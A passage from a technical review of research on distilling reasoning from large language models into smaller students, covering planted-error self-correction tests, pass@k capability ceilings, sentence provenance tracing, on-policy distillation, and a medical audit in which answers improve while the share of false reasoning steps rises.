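A student that ends with the right answer may have repaired the error, or it may never have used the faulty step. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* by grading the trace's conclusion separately from the final answer that follows it. In one example, the 32B R1 student carried the error 3 + 4 = 6 through the trace and concluded $20, then gave $18 as its final answer.

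On GSM8K, the R1 students with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters usually gave the right answer without correcting the planted error in their traces. They did this in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than all three, openly corrected it in 42.7%.

Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries "hidden self-correction" and tried to rule out that the students had memorised the answers or had solved the problems afresh without using the trace. The students also recovered on newly written problems, so they had not just memorised the answers. They still recovered when they could no longer see the question, and also when they had to begin the final answer with "Based on my thinking above", but this is weaker evidence that they used the trace. A trace usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a student could still solve the problem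 afresh from those, and it could write the required opening without acting on it.

Phan and colleagues also improved error detection by amplifying a direction they found in the models' internal activity. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also reports a readable error signal, but attempts to redirect the reasoning with it failed, even in a model trained with RL.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) distinguish three outcomes of a planted error: it carries through to a wrong answer, the model openly corrects it, or the model silently bypasses it. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B carried the error through in 5.1% of its GSM8K continuations and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in 12.4% and 65.5%. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to RL, but DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning alone,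 so the result is, if anything, evidence in favor of distillation. It may overstate how well the student handles errors, though, because for this student they planted the errors in the written solution that follows the trace. If the trace was still in context, the student could have copied the right answer from it.

Open correction and silent bypass are also hard to tell apart. Jia and Mu took the continuations from a third model, Gemma-2-9B, that did not end in a wrong answer, and had a language model sort them. It labelled from 4.0% to 89.2% of them as silent bypass, depending on how the instructions were worded. The wording did not affect the count of errors carried through, but any claim that a student "ignores" errors rather than correcting them needs a precise definition and human checks.

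The difficulty of the task matters even more. Altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K but 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. A model that can solve an easy problem without its trace doesn't need to follow a bad step, so silent recovery on GSM8K is weak evidence of how the same model treats its trace on problems where it needs one.

### The teacher's size and the student's own mistakes

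Anand reports in an abstract that RL-trained teachers, including R1, recovered from up to 90.2% of planted arithmetic errors, while much smaller distilled students often passed over the errors and still reached the correct answer. The main difficulty with this comparison is that the teachers and students differ in size as well as training. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and its students have at most 70 billion. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stronger models often backtrack successfully from a weaker model's incorrect partial traces, so a large teacher would have an advantage however its students had learned.

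A fairer comparison is between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the RL-trained QwQ-32B, which started from the same model. Von Recum and colleagues asked both to find the first mistake in other models' solutions. On multistep arithmetic they scored almost the same, 90.3% for QwQ and 89.4% for the distilled model. But QwQ did much better on logical deduction (66.9% against 31.4%), matching brackets (66.7% against 42.4%) and sorting words (53.2% against 30.7%). The models are the same size, so the training method may explain these gaps, although they were also trained on different data.

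A planted error is also text that the student would probably not have written. The student may spot it more easily than a natural mistake, or may perform badly just because the text is unfamiliar. The same doubt applies to tests that plant a wrong first answer in a medical question, covered in a later section. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on artificial errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when the artificial ones covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

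Phan and colleagues' figures for ordinary GSM8K traces, without planted errors, also support this. The 8B student's trace reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of problems. Its final answer was still right on 1.9% of all problems, or about one in nine of those with a wrong trace. The share was one in fifteen for the 14B student and one in eleven for the 32B. After planted errors, the same students usually recovered. Some of this difference comes from the problems, since a student's own mistakes cluster on problems it finds hard, while an error can be planted in one it would otherwise solve easily. Even so, a high recovery rate after planted errors doesn't show how often a student will catch its own mistakes.

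## Unfamiliar problems and new abilities: the evidence that something real is learned

Much of the evidence so far fits a modest account of distillation, in which the student mainly learns to use abilities it already had. On that account, a distilled student shouldn't solve problems that its base model can't solve in any number of attempts. If students instead learn only to imitate the surface of the reasoning, their gains should disappear on kinds of problems absent from the training traces. Each prediction fails in some experiments, and these are the best evidence that students learn something real. That evidence is much weaker for the smallest students.

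### Solving a problem at least once

An ordinary test score measures how often a single attempt succeeds. To find out what a model can solve at all, researchers let it try many times and estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For each problem they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 56 of them contain no correct attempt, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The earlier formula for independent attempts would give 0.67. That formula is correct when used with the model's true success rate, but its result is too low on average when the rate is estimated from a few attempts.

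Two invented student models show why large values of k matter. The middle columns give each model's success rate per attempt on a two-problem test.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base student | 10% | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Student that uses old abilities more reliably | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Student that has learned something new | 50% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

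Both students score 40% on a single attempt. Given 256 attempts, the base student catches up with the first, because it could already solve problem A occasionally, but it never catches up with the second. In practice, failed attempts can't prove that a success rate is exactly zero. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256, so an ability that seems new may have been there before but almost never appeared.

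### A ceiling that distillation raised

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k mainly to study RL. In one run, 450 steps of RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. So RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, as with the first invented student.

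Yue and colleagues then compared four models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, an RL-trained version and a distilled student, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The student performed well above the base model however many attempts they allowed. They conclude that distillation, unlike RL, can bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *RLKD*, found a similar gap on AIME 2024. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 13 of the 30 problems and the distilled student 25.

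This is the most direct evidence against the view that distillation only brings out old abilities. But it comes from a single distilled model, which learned from 800,000 samples and a teacher almost a hundred times its size. The RL-trained version learned only from its own attempts. The contrast with RL is also less sharp than the conclusion suggests. On MATH500, the models trained with each of the six RL methods that Yue and colleagues tried scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at 256 attempts, though every model was close to the maximum.

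More seriously, one attempt by the distilled student is not comparable to one by the base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B works well only up to about 4,000 tokens, while its distilled version writes far longer traces, which can hold several tries at the same problem. In a study of a 32-billion-parameter model described below, distillation made the average response to an AIME problem 12 times as long. At that ratio, 64 attempts by the student contain as much text as nearly 800 by the base model. Given many more than 64 attempts, the related Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 AIME problems, not far from 25. Comparing the models at equal numbers of tokens would show how much of the gap remains. Even if most of it disappeared, the student would still have learned to choose among its own tries.

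Lucky guesses also affect these counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems that the base and RL-trained models had solved. The base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME.

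Human readers also miss errors. One of the AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct concerns a town where everyone owns candy hearts and some people own a diamond ring, golf clubs or a garden spade. The base model has to work out how many people own all four. It should subtract 905 from 2,024, but it writes 1,924 − 805. Both numbers are 100 too small, so the errors cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but the arithmetic came out right by luck. Luck of this kind raises the base model's ceiling, so it can't easily explain why the distilled student exceeds that ceiling.

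### Which model a sentence came from

Pass@k counts solved problems but doesn't show what the student took from its teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) approaches this question through provenance tracing, which compares how likely three models are to write the same sentence.

1. The distilled student answers test questions, 16 times each for AIME 2024 and 8 times each for GPQA Diamond.
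2. A program splits each answer into sentences.
3. The teacher, the original student and the distilled student each read the answer, and the program records the probability each gives to every token, given all the text before it.
4. For each model, the program takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a sentence. If a sentence has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its score is the cube root of 0.216, which is 0.6.
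5. The program sorts the sentence by comparing the three scores.

T, S and D are the scores for the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. If all three are within 0.1 of each other, the sentence is shared. Otherwise, it is teacher-originated if T exceeds S by more than a threshold β, and student-originated if S exceeds T by more than β. If T and S are close but D differs, the sentence is boosted, meaning that the teacher and the original student might both have written it and distillation made it more likely. Liu, Yan and colleagues based the 0.1 value on the judgments of ten annotators and chose a β between 0.1 and 0.2 for each model and test to keep the categories as distinct as possible. Four invented sentences show the rule with β = 0.15.

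| Sentence | T | S | D | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So 2x = 14 and x = 7." | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Shared |
| "But the second root is negative, so I should test it." | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 | Teacher-originated |
| "Step 2: Simplify the expression." | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Student-originated |
| "Let me check that sum again." | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Boosted |

They applied this to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and to DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later student of R1. On average, more than 70% of sentences were teacher-originated or boosted, so the students did not revert to their old habits on new questions. Teacher-originated sentences were most common early in an answer, where the student analyses the question and plans. On both tests, teacher-originated sentences made up a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers. However, in LIMO-v2,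 a 32-billion-parameter student trained on about 800 examples, boosted sentences late in the answer were more common when the answer was right. An old habit that distillation strengthens may therefore help a large student but hurt a small one.

As a check, they repeated the tracing on an R1 student with another strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, in the teacher's place. Few sentences then counted as teacher-originated. The student had evidently picked up habits particular to R1, not just those common to all good reasoning models.

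But a habit can be a matter of style, and the method doesn't test whether a sentence is true. Liu, Yan and colleagues found that in mathematics most of the teacher-originated sentences carry out operations, and checks of those operations are the next most common kind. That fits learning better than it fits copying stock phrases. The link between these sentences and right answers is weaker evidence, because it was measured across all the questions together. Easy questions may lead the student both to write like R1 and to answer correctly. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would control for difficulty.

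The categories also have flaws. If a sentence isn't classed as shared, its label depends only on T and S. With T = 0.5 and S = D = 0.3, the rule labels a sentence teacher-originated even though distillation left its probability unchanged. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, almost everything after about 4,000 tokens counts as teacher-originated. The original student model can't handle text of that length, so it probably gives any continuation a low probability, regardless of where the idea came from.

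Liu, Yan and colleagues also went beyond correlation by training new students on selected teacher responses. For each training question, they chose from several responses the one with the most teacher-originated sentences. Across four teacher-student pairs, this raised average maths scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with choosing a response at random. Longer responses can contain more such sentences, so part of the gain may come from length.

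### What 920 solutions can teach

The R1 students trained on so many problems that it is hard to name a kind of mathematics they had not seen. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, used a much smaller training set. They had R1 solve each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the solutions, including the wrong ones, which were about 15% of the total. (The published version, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026), gives the number of problems as "less than 920".) They compared the result with three models that other groups had trained from the same base model with RL alone. The table gives scores in per cent. HMMT is another American competition for high-school students, and the problems are from February 2025.

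| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@8 | HMMT, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@8 | GPQA Diamond, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 16.8 | 46.9 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 34.9 |
| Distilled | 920 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 34.6 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| DAPO-32B (RL) | 17,000 | 50.6 | 71.3 | 13.8 | 28.3 | 48.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RL) | 57,000 | 41.9 | 65.9 | 20.9 | 38.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-32B (RL) | 8,000 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 48.4 |

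The distilled model did best on every test. The HMMT result is particularly strong because the competition took place after DeepSeek released R1, so neither the teacher nor the student can have memorised the problems. One attempt by the distilled model succeeded more than three times as often as the best of eight attempts by the base model.

The counts of training problems understate how much training distillation depends on, since each of the 920 solutions draws on all the training that went into R1. The scoring rules also hurt DAPO-32B, which had trained only on problems with whole-number answers. On MATH500, where many answers are fractions, it scored 68.0%, against 93.8% for the distilled model.

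GPQA Diamond is closer to a test of transfer, because its questions are about physics, chemistry and biology, while the training set was all mathematics. The distilled model gained 25 points there. It can't have learned chemistry from AIME solutions, so it must have made better use of facts it had already learned. This contradicts the prediction that only the layout carries over to a new field. But Open-Reasoner-Zero gained nearly as much without a teacher, so the result doesn't show that the student needed R1 to improve.

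Hu, Lu and colleagues also stopped the distilled model from writing "wait", "maybe", "alternatively", "but" and other words that were common in its traces and rare in those of the RL-trained models. Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024, but only from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH500, where problems are easier. In one printed trace, the model switches to Chinese where it would have expressed doubt, writes that the method may take too long or that something is wrong, and then returns to English. This is good evidence that the model had learned when to question its work, as well as how R1 words its doubts, because a model that had learned only to write "wait" would have had no doubts to express in Chinese. The drop in score is harder to interpret, because banning "but" disturbs a model's writing in many ways unrelated to checking.

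### Students that are too small

That student has 32 billion parameters, which is large for distillation. Students of up to about 3 billion parameters don't benefit consistently from a strong teacher's long traces. They often do better with shorter, simpler ones, and mixing long and short traces can also help. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues argue that such failures occur because a large reasoning model can also solve hard problems without writing much, whereas a weaker model has no comparable internal ability to fall back on when it reasons for itself.

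In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of size with a well-controlled design. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, can answer with or without a reasoning trace. It answered every training question both ways, and they trained one set of Qwen2.5 students on the direct answers and another on the traces. Any difference between the two sets must come from the traces, since the teacher and the questions were the same. The next table shows how many points students trained only on mathematics, with about 300,000 examples, gained or lost by training on traces instead of direct answers.

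| Student size | Maths, open-ended | General, multiple-choice | General, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −5.3 | −14.9 | −23.6 |
| 1.5 billion | +3.2 | −8.1 | −12.5 |
| 3 billion | +12.0 | −0.5 | −11.2 |
| 7 billion | +14.0 | +6.6 | −6.1 |
| 14 billion | +14.9 | +8.7 | −1.6 |

The last two columns show results in fields absent from the training data. The multiple-choice questions cover common sense and general knowledge, and the open-ended tasks cover reading comprehension and following instructions. Training on maths traces improved results on the general multiple-choice questions only in students with at least 7 billion parameters. It worsened results on the open-ended tasks at every size, though only slightly at 14 billion. Students trained on direct answers to the same maths questions did not show this decline, so the traces caused it rather than the subject.

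When the training data was more varied, with 1.3 million general examples, traces raised even the smallest student's score on open-ended maths, from 17.7% to 22.4%, and the 3-billion-parameter student's from 39.9% to 55.4%. A small student can thus learn from long traces in the fields they cover, but it has much more trouble applying what it learned to other fields.

Boizard and colleagues place a threshold at 7 billion parameters, but it concerns the best use of computing power. Traces are 5 to 20 times as long as direct answers, so a developer with a fixed computing budget could train a larger model on direct answers instead. That was the better choice for most tasks. Traces were better only on open-ended tasks, and only from 7 billion parameters. It is therefore a misreading to cite the threshold as the size below which students cannot learn to reason.

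They also found that traces with wrong answers were longer than those with right answers, about twice as long for the smallest student and 1.5 times as long for the largest. In some of the traces they read, small students followed dead ends and restated the question without making progress. Hard questions would also produce this difference in length, since they require more writing and cause more failures. When Boizard and colleagues cut off traces that passed a certain length, accuracy fell by enough to cancel the savings, so some of the long traces must have been leading to a right answer.

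### When the teacher corrects the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation gives a student the practice with its own mistakes that teacher forcing leaves out. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher then reads it and gives a probability to each token, as in provenance tracing. In the version that Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, used, the training signal for the token y_t is

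a_t = log p_teacher(y_t) − log p_student(y_t)

with both probabilities depending on the question and on everything the student has written so far. Training makes the token more likely if a_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the student has just finished a sound calculation and writes "Wait", to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.05. The signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so the student learns not to hesitate there. If it writes the correct "4" with a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives that token 0.8, the signal is about +1.4. The student gets such feedback at every token, including those that follow an error of its own, and nobody needs to know the right answer.

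In experiments published in August 2026, Li, Kong and colleagues trained students of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, most of them R1 students, mainly on maths problems in English. The choice of problems made almost no difference. Problems the teacher had failed on all four tries improved the students as much as problems it had solved every time. This supports their view that the student learns the teacher's way of working rather than its answers to particular questions.

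They then tested the students on maths problems in Chinese, and on long problems that chain several shorter ones together, so that each part needs the answer to the one before. The results depended on whether the teacher was built on the same base model as the student (same-origin) or a different one (cross-origin). Students came close to a same-origin teacher's scores on both kinds of test, but gained less from a cross-origin teacher, even when it was the stronger model. For example, the 7-billion-parameter student learned much less from the cross-origin Light-R1-14B than from the weaker, same-origin Polaris-7B, and with Light-R1-14B as its teacher it barely improved on the long problems.

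The same division appeared across fields. Students trained on maths with a same-origin teacher did about as well at programming as students trained on programming problems. With a cross-origin teacher, students trained on programming did clearly better. Li, Kong and colleagues explain this by how closely the teacher's and student's predictions match. They compared the two models' 16 most likely next tokens and found that the overlap grew during training with same-origin teachers but stayed flat or shrank with cross-origin ones.

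These are the clearest demonstrations of broad transfer, but they give little support to ordinary distillation from a large model. Many of the same-origin teachers were no larger than their students. JustRL-1.5B, for example, is the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student after further RL, so its own student only has to recover the changes that RL made to an otherwise identical model. A much larger teacher will usually be cross-origin, and transfer from cross-origin teachers was narrow.

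Learning from a teacher also does not always improve a student's reasoning. JustRL-1.5B is worse at science than its student, and training with it lowered the student's score on GPQA Diamond, whether the training questions were about science or mathematics. The student became more like its teacher in general, including where the teacher was weak.

In *Masked Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati compared on-policy distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, using Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a student with 0.5 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, a number puzzle that requires a search. They also varied how much of the teacher's trace the student could see in training, to find out whether a student can absorb the steps and then answer without writing them out, and how this affects its performance on unfamiliar problems.

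Their follow-up, *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026), answers the question for larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. In the main experiments each model was its own teacher. The teacher copy saw part or all of a finished trace, and the student copy had to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the trace. Fine-tuning on shortened traces also raised scores on familiar problems, but the on-policy students did consistently better on unfamiliar ones, such as competition maths after training on GSM8K. Since teacher and student were the same model, the difference must come from the training method.

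The study also shows when a student needs its written steps. On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter student learned to answer with almost no trace and still scored about 92%, against 94% for the teacher with its full trace. On the other task, colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour, the student that had to answer without a trace scored 12%, down from 29% before training. Students that kept part of the trace did slightly better than the teacher's 92%. On a problem of this kind, the written steps evidently let the model do reasoning that it can't do without them, whereas on an easy word problem they may contribute almost nothing.

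### Rewarding the plan instead of the wording

Xu and colleagues, whose AIME results appeared above, tried to get students to copy the structure of a teacher's reasoning without having to match its wording. In their method, RLKD, a language model first rewrites the teacher's and student's traces as lists of steps. Each step has a plan (what to work out next, and why), a question and an answer. A second model compares the two lists from the top. A step earns 1 point if the plans match, halved if the questions differ and halved again if the answers differ. Scoring stops at the first plan that doesn't match.

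Suppose the first step matches fully, the second has a different answer, the third has a different question and answer, and the fourth has a different plan. The student then earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 points, regardless of the later steps. Xu and colleagues combine this score with a reward for the right final answer and train the student by RL.

With 3,200 training problems, RLKD raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 10.3% to 21.0% and its pass@64, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, from 43.3% to 70.0%. The pass@64 gain is large for a model trained by RL, but it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because RLKD's reward contains information from R1. The gains were small for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from R1's traces. Its AIME score rose from 52.4% to 53.6%, and it solved one more of the 30 problems within 64 attempts.

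To test transfer, Xu and colleagues picked the 3,200 training problems that differed most from their test questions and trained the same base model on them with either RLKD or fine-tuning on R1's traces. Scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond rose steadily with RLKD and fell with fine-tuning. These results don't prove their conclusion that fine-tuning teaches memorisation and RLKD teaches authentic reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the same base model and reached 52.4% on AIME through fine-tuning alone, with far more data. The fall may be typical of a 7-billion-parameter model in the first hundred steps of learning a new style. The comparison also lacks a model trained with the reward for right answers but not the reward for structure, so the rise could come from ordinary RL.

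The reward still favours imitation. A student that finds a valid solution by a different route gets no points for structure if its first plan differs from R1's. If it follows R1's plan, it gets at least half a point per step for asking the same questions, even when every intermediate answer is wrong.

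## Medicine: better answers, less reliable steps

Almost all the gains in the previous section are in final answers. Jiang and colleagues, who found the step that confused diluting urine with concentrating it, measured whether a student's steps improve along with its answers. In their May 2026 audit of medical traces, the most detailed available, the student's steps got worse even though its answers improved.

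### How the audit worked

The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, which answered without its long thinking mode. For each of 10,178 training questions from MedQA, the set of US-style licensing questions, Jiang and colleagues collected two traces that ended in the right answer. Each trace could be at most 2,048 tokens long, so the traces resemble textbook explanations more than R1's long searches. If the teacher got a question wrong five times in a row, the researchers gave it the correct answer as a hint. They then fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

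The base student, the distilled student and the teacher all answered the 1,273 test questions. A program split one trace per question into steps, at numbered lines if there were any and otherwise at paragraphs. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step by itself. It saw the question, the options, the correct answer and the one step, but not the rest of the trace, so a persuasive overall argument couldn't sway it. Its instructions were to ignore tone, fluency and confidence and to decide only whether the medical content was false. It labelled each step as correct, an error or uncertain. The measure is

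step error rate = errors / (errors + correct steps)

which leaves out the uncertain steps, about 9% of each student's total.

### Higher scores and more false steps

| | Base student | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer (%) | 72.9 | 76.3 | – |
| Accuracy, vote over 64 answers (%) | 74.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | – |
| Steps judged correct | 7,081 | 4,058 | 5,700 |
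| Steps judged false | 3,117 | 4,113 | 1,194 |
| Step error rate (%) | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 80% confident about a group of answers and gets 70% of them right, the error for that group is 0.10. The table gives the average error over all groups. The distillation therefore succeeded on every measure that developers usually report.

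The step error rate rose because the distilled student wrote about a third more false steps than the base student and 43% fewer correct ones. The loss of correct steps alone would have raised the error rate to 43%. That loss could make the result look worse than it is, because the missing steps might have been trivial, such as repeating the patient's symptoms. But Jiang and colleagues also cut the traces for 500 questions into chunks of whole sentences. The distilled student's traces had only 10% fewer chunks, yet the number of correct chunks fell by half, from 1,025 to 516. Text with errors had therefore replaced much of the correct text.

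Pooling all the steps gives long traces more weight. Jiang and colleagues also calculated the difference for each question and averaged those differences, which gave an increase of 16.1 points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7).

On the 784 questions that both students got right, the step error rate was 22.1% for the base student and 37.5% for the distilled one. On the 207 questions that both got wrong, the rates were 49.4% and 74.8%. A right answer is therefore some evidence of better steps, but filtering traces by their answers would still leave many false steps. If a developer trained the next student on the distilled student's traces with right answers, about 40% of the judged steps in them would be false.

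On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the student's accuracy barely changed, going from 59.6% to 59.4%, but its step error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%. So the extra false steps are not simply a tradeoff for better answers. On 298 longer clinical cases from MedBullets5, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.4%, and the error rate, counted by sentence chunks, rose from 65.5% to 78.4%.

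### How the vote improves

In the 64-answer test, the model answers each question 64 times, and the most frequent option counts as its final answer. Two invented questions, both with B as the correct answer, show how a modest shift in the answers can change the result.

| | A | B (correct) | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, base student | 32 | 22 | 7 | 3 | A |
| Question 1, distilled student | 17 | 40 | 5 | 2 | B |
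| Question 2, base student | 4 | 56 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Question 2, distilled student | 6 | 54 | 3 | 1 | B |

On the first question, B gains 18 votes and overtakes A. On the second, B loses two votes but still wins. Over both questions, the share of votes for the correct option rises from 61% to 73%, while the share of questions it wins rises from 50% to 100%. The real figures show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the average share of votes for the correct option rising by 4.7 points and accuracy by vote rising by 9.7 points (the counts in the next table imply 9.3).

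Jiang and colleagues grouped the test questions by where the correct option had ranked among the base student's votes.

| Rank of the correct option | Questions | Change in its vote share (points) | Questions gained | Questions lost | Change in step error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 951 | −2.2 | 0 | 40 | +15.1 |
| Second | 196 | +28.0 | 123 | 0 | +19.3 |
| Third | 56 | +20.2 | 21 | 0 | +20.4 |
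| Fourth | 22 | +27.5 | 8 | 0 | +23.0 |
| Never chosen | 48 | +18.5 | 7 | 0 | +14.0 |

Of the 159 questions that the distilled student gained, the base student's second choice had been correct on 123. The grouping partly creates this pattern, because a changed model can only gain questions the base student got wrong and lose ones it got right. But 159 gains against 40 losses is a real improvement, and the distilled student chose the correct answer far more often when it had been the base student's second choice (63%) than when the base student had never chosen it (15%). In medicine, at least, most of the gain came from choosing better among answers the student could already produce, as the modest account of distillation predicts.

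The last column shows that the rate of false steps rose in every group, including the 951 questions that the base student already got right. The increase therefore can't be explained only by the distilled student attempting hard questions it used to get wrong. The vote does not depend on whether the sentences in the 64 traces are true, so the answers can improve while the steps become less reliable.

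### Which steps go wrong

To find out where the errors were, Jiang and colleagues sorted the steps by key words. The error rate rose most in steps that introduce or weigh a possible diagnosis, from 31.1% to 61.8%. It rose by 15.6 to 20.4 points in other kinds of steps, such as ruling out an option or stating a medical fact.

That peak is probably unreliable, though it would be alarming if it were real, because a doctor reading the trace most needs those steps to be right. Kimi had the correct answer when it judged the steps. If the answer was pulmonary embolism, it may have marked "this could be pneumonia" as false even when pneumonia was reasonable to consider. When Jiang and colleagues hid the answer from the judge, on 500 questions, the rate for these steps rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the average difference per question could be due to chance (p = 0.071). They do not rely on the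 peak for their main claim. The overall increase hardly depends on it, since the rate for all steps still rose from 28.8% to 46.2% with the answer hidden.

The student may write false steps because it picks an option first and then writes whatever seems to support it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues cut each trace off after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on. After each cut, they added "The answer is (" and recorded the student's probabilities for A, B, C and D. If the student decides first, it should favour its eventual answer before the first step and after every step.

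| | Base student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before any step | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Steps until the answer is settled | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Lowest probability of that answer during the trace | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The distilled student settled on its answer later and wavered more, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. So a growing habit of deciding first can't be why its steps got worse. But the test doesn't rule out the habit in either student. The distilled student's traces averaged seven steps, and its answer was usually settled before the end of the second, so most of what it wrote came after the decision.

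The student's tone would give a reader little warning of its added errors. Within a trace, steps with words like "may" or "likely" were about 24 percentage points more likely to be false than other steps, both before and after distillation. But the student used such words barely more often after distillation, although its error rate was far higher.

### Whether the judge can be trusted

All of this depends on a language model's opinion of what is medically false, and different judges gave very different rates.

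| Judge | Base error rate (%) | Distilled error rate (%) | Distilled steps left uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6 | 50.3 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.6, answer hidden | 28.8 | 46.2 | 2 |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7 | 17.3 | 69 |
| GLM-4-32B, not told to ignore style | 11.6 | 26.0 | 56 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2 | 26.0 | 76 |

Every judge found more errors after distillation, but 50.3% is not a reliable estimate of the share of the student's steps that are false. Jiang and colleagues say the same, and base their argument on the difference between the two students. The results from the two smaller judges are weaker support than they appear in the table, because those judges marked most steps uncertain. If every uncertain step were correct, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM (when told to ignore style) and 0.25 for Hunyuan, but would still be 18.1 for Kimi.

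In the two GLM rows, the gap between the students nearly doubled, from 7.7 to 14.3 points, when the judge was not told to ignore style. Some of what an ordinary judge counts as error is therefore a reaction to confident phrasing.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether style still affected the judgments by having Kimi turn the base student's outlines into prose and the distilled student's prose into outlines, without changing the content. When Kimi judged the rewritten steps, the error rate was 26.1% for the base student and 47.7% for the distilled student. The test is weakened by its reliance on Kimi to check its own rewrites for changes in content as well as to judge them. A clear gap also remained when the traces were split differently, at 13.4 points per question with sentence chunks and 15.2 with chunks of a fixed number of words.

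The flawed exam questions that Liu and colleagues found are too few to matter much, and both students answered the same ones.

The best check on Kimi is the two clinical experts' blind labelling of 450 steps, described earlier. By both experts' labels, the teacher's steps were the most reliable and the distilled student's the least. The gap between the students was 13.0 points for one expert and 12.9 for the other. Most of the steps they flagged contained medical falsehoods.

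The raw counts are much closer than those gaps. One expert flagged 47 of the base student's 150 steps and 53 of the distilled student's, and the other flagged 46 and 56. The reason is that Jiang and colleagues drew the sample partly by Kimi's labels and afterwards weighted the results to match the full set of traces. Ignoring the different kinds of step, the calculation is

expert's error rate = q × h₁ + (1 − q) × h₂

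where q is the share of steps that Kimi flagged, h₁ is the share of those that the expert also flags, and h₂ is the share of the remaining steps that the expert flags. Suppose that h₁ is 0.7 and h₂ is 0.1 for both students. If q goes from 0.3 to 0.5, the expert's rate goes from 0.28 to 0.40, a rise of 12 points, even though the expert treated the two students' steps exactly alike.

This is a sound way to estimate a rate from a small sample. The experts confirmed that Kimi's labels track real errors, but the size of the gap still comes partly from Kimi's count. Experts could measure the gap without Kimi by labelling a plain random sample of steps, but that sample would have to be larger.

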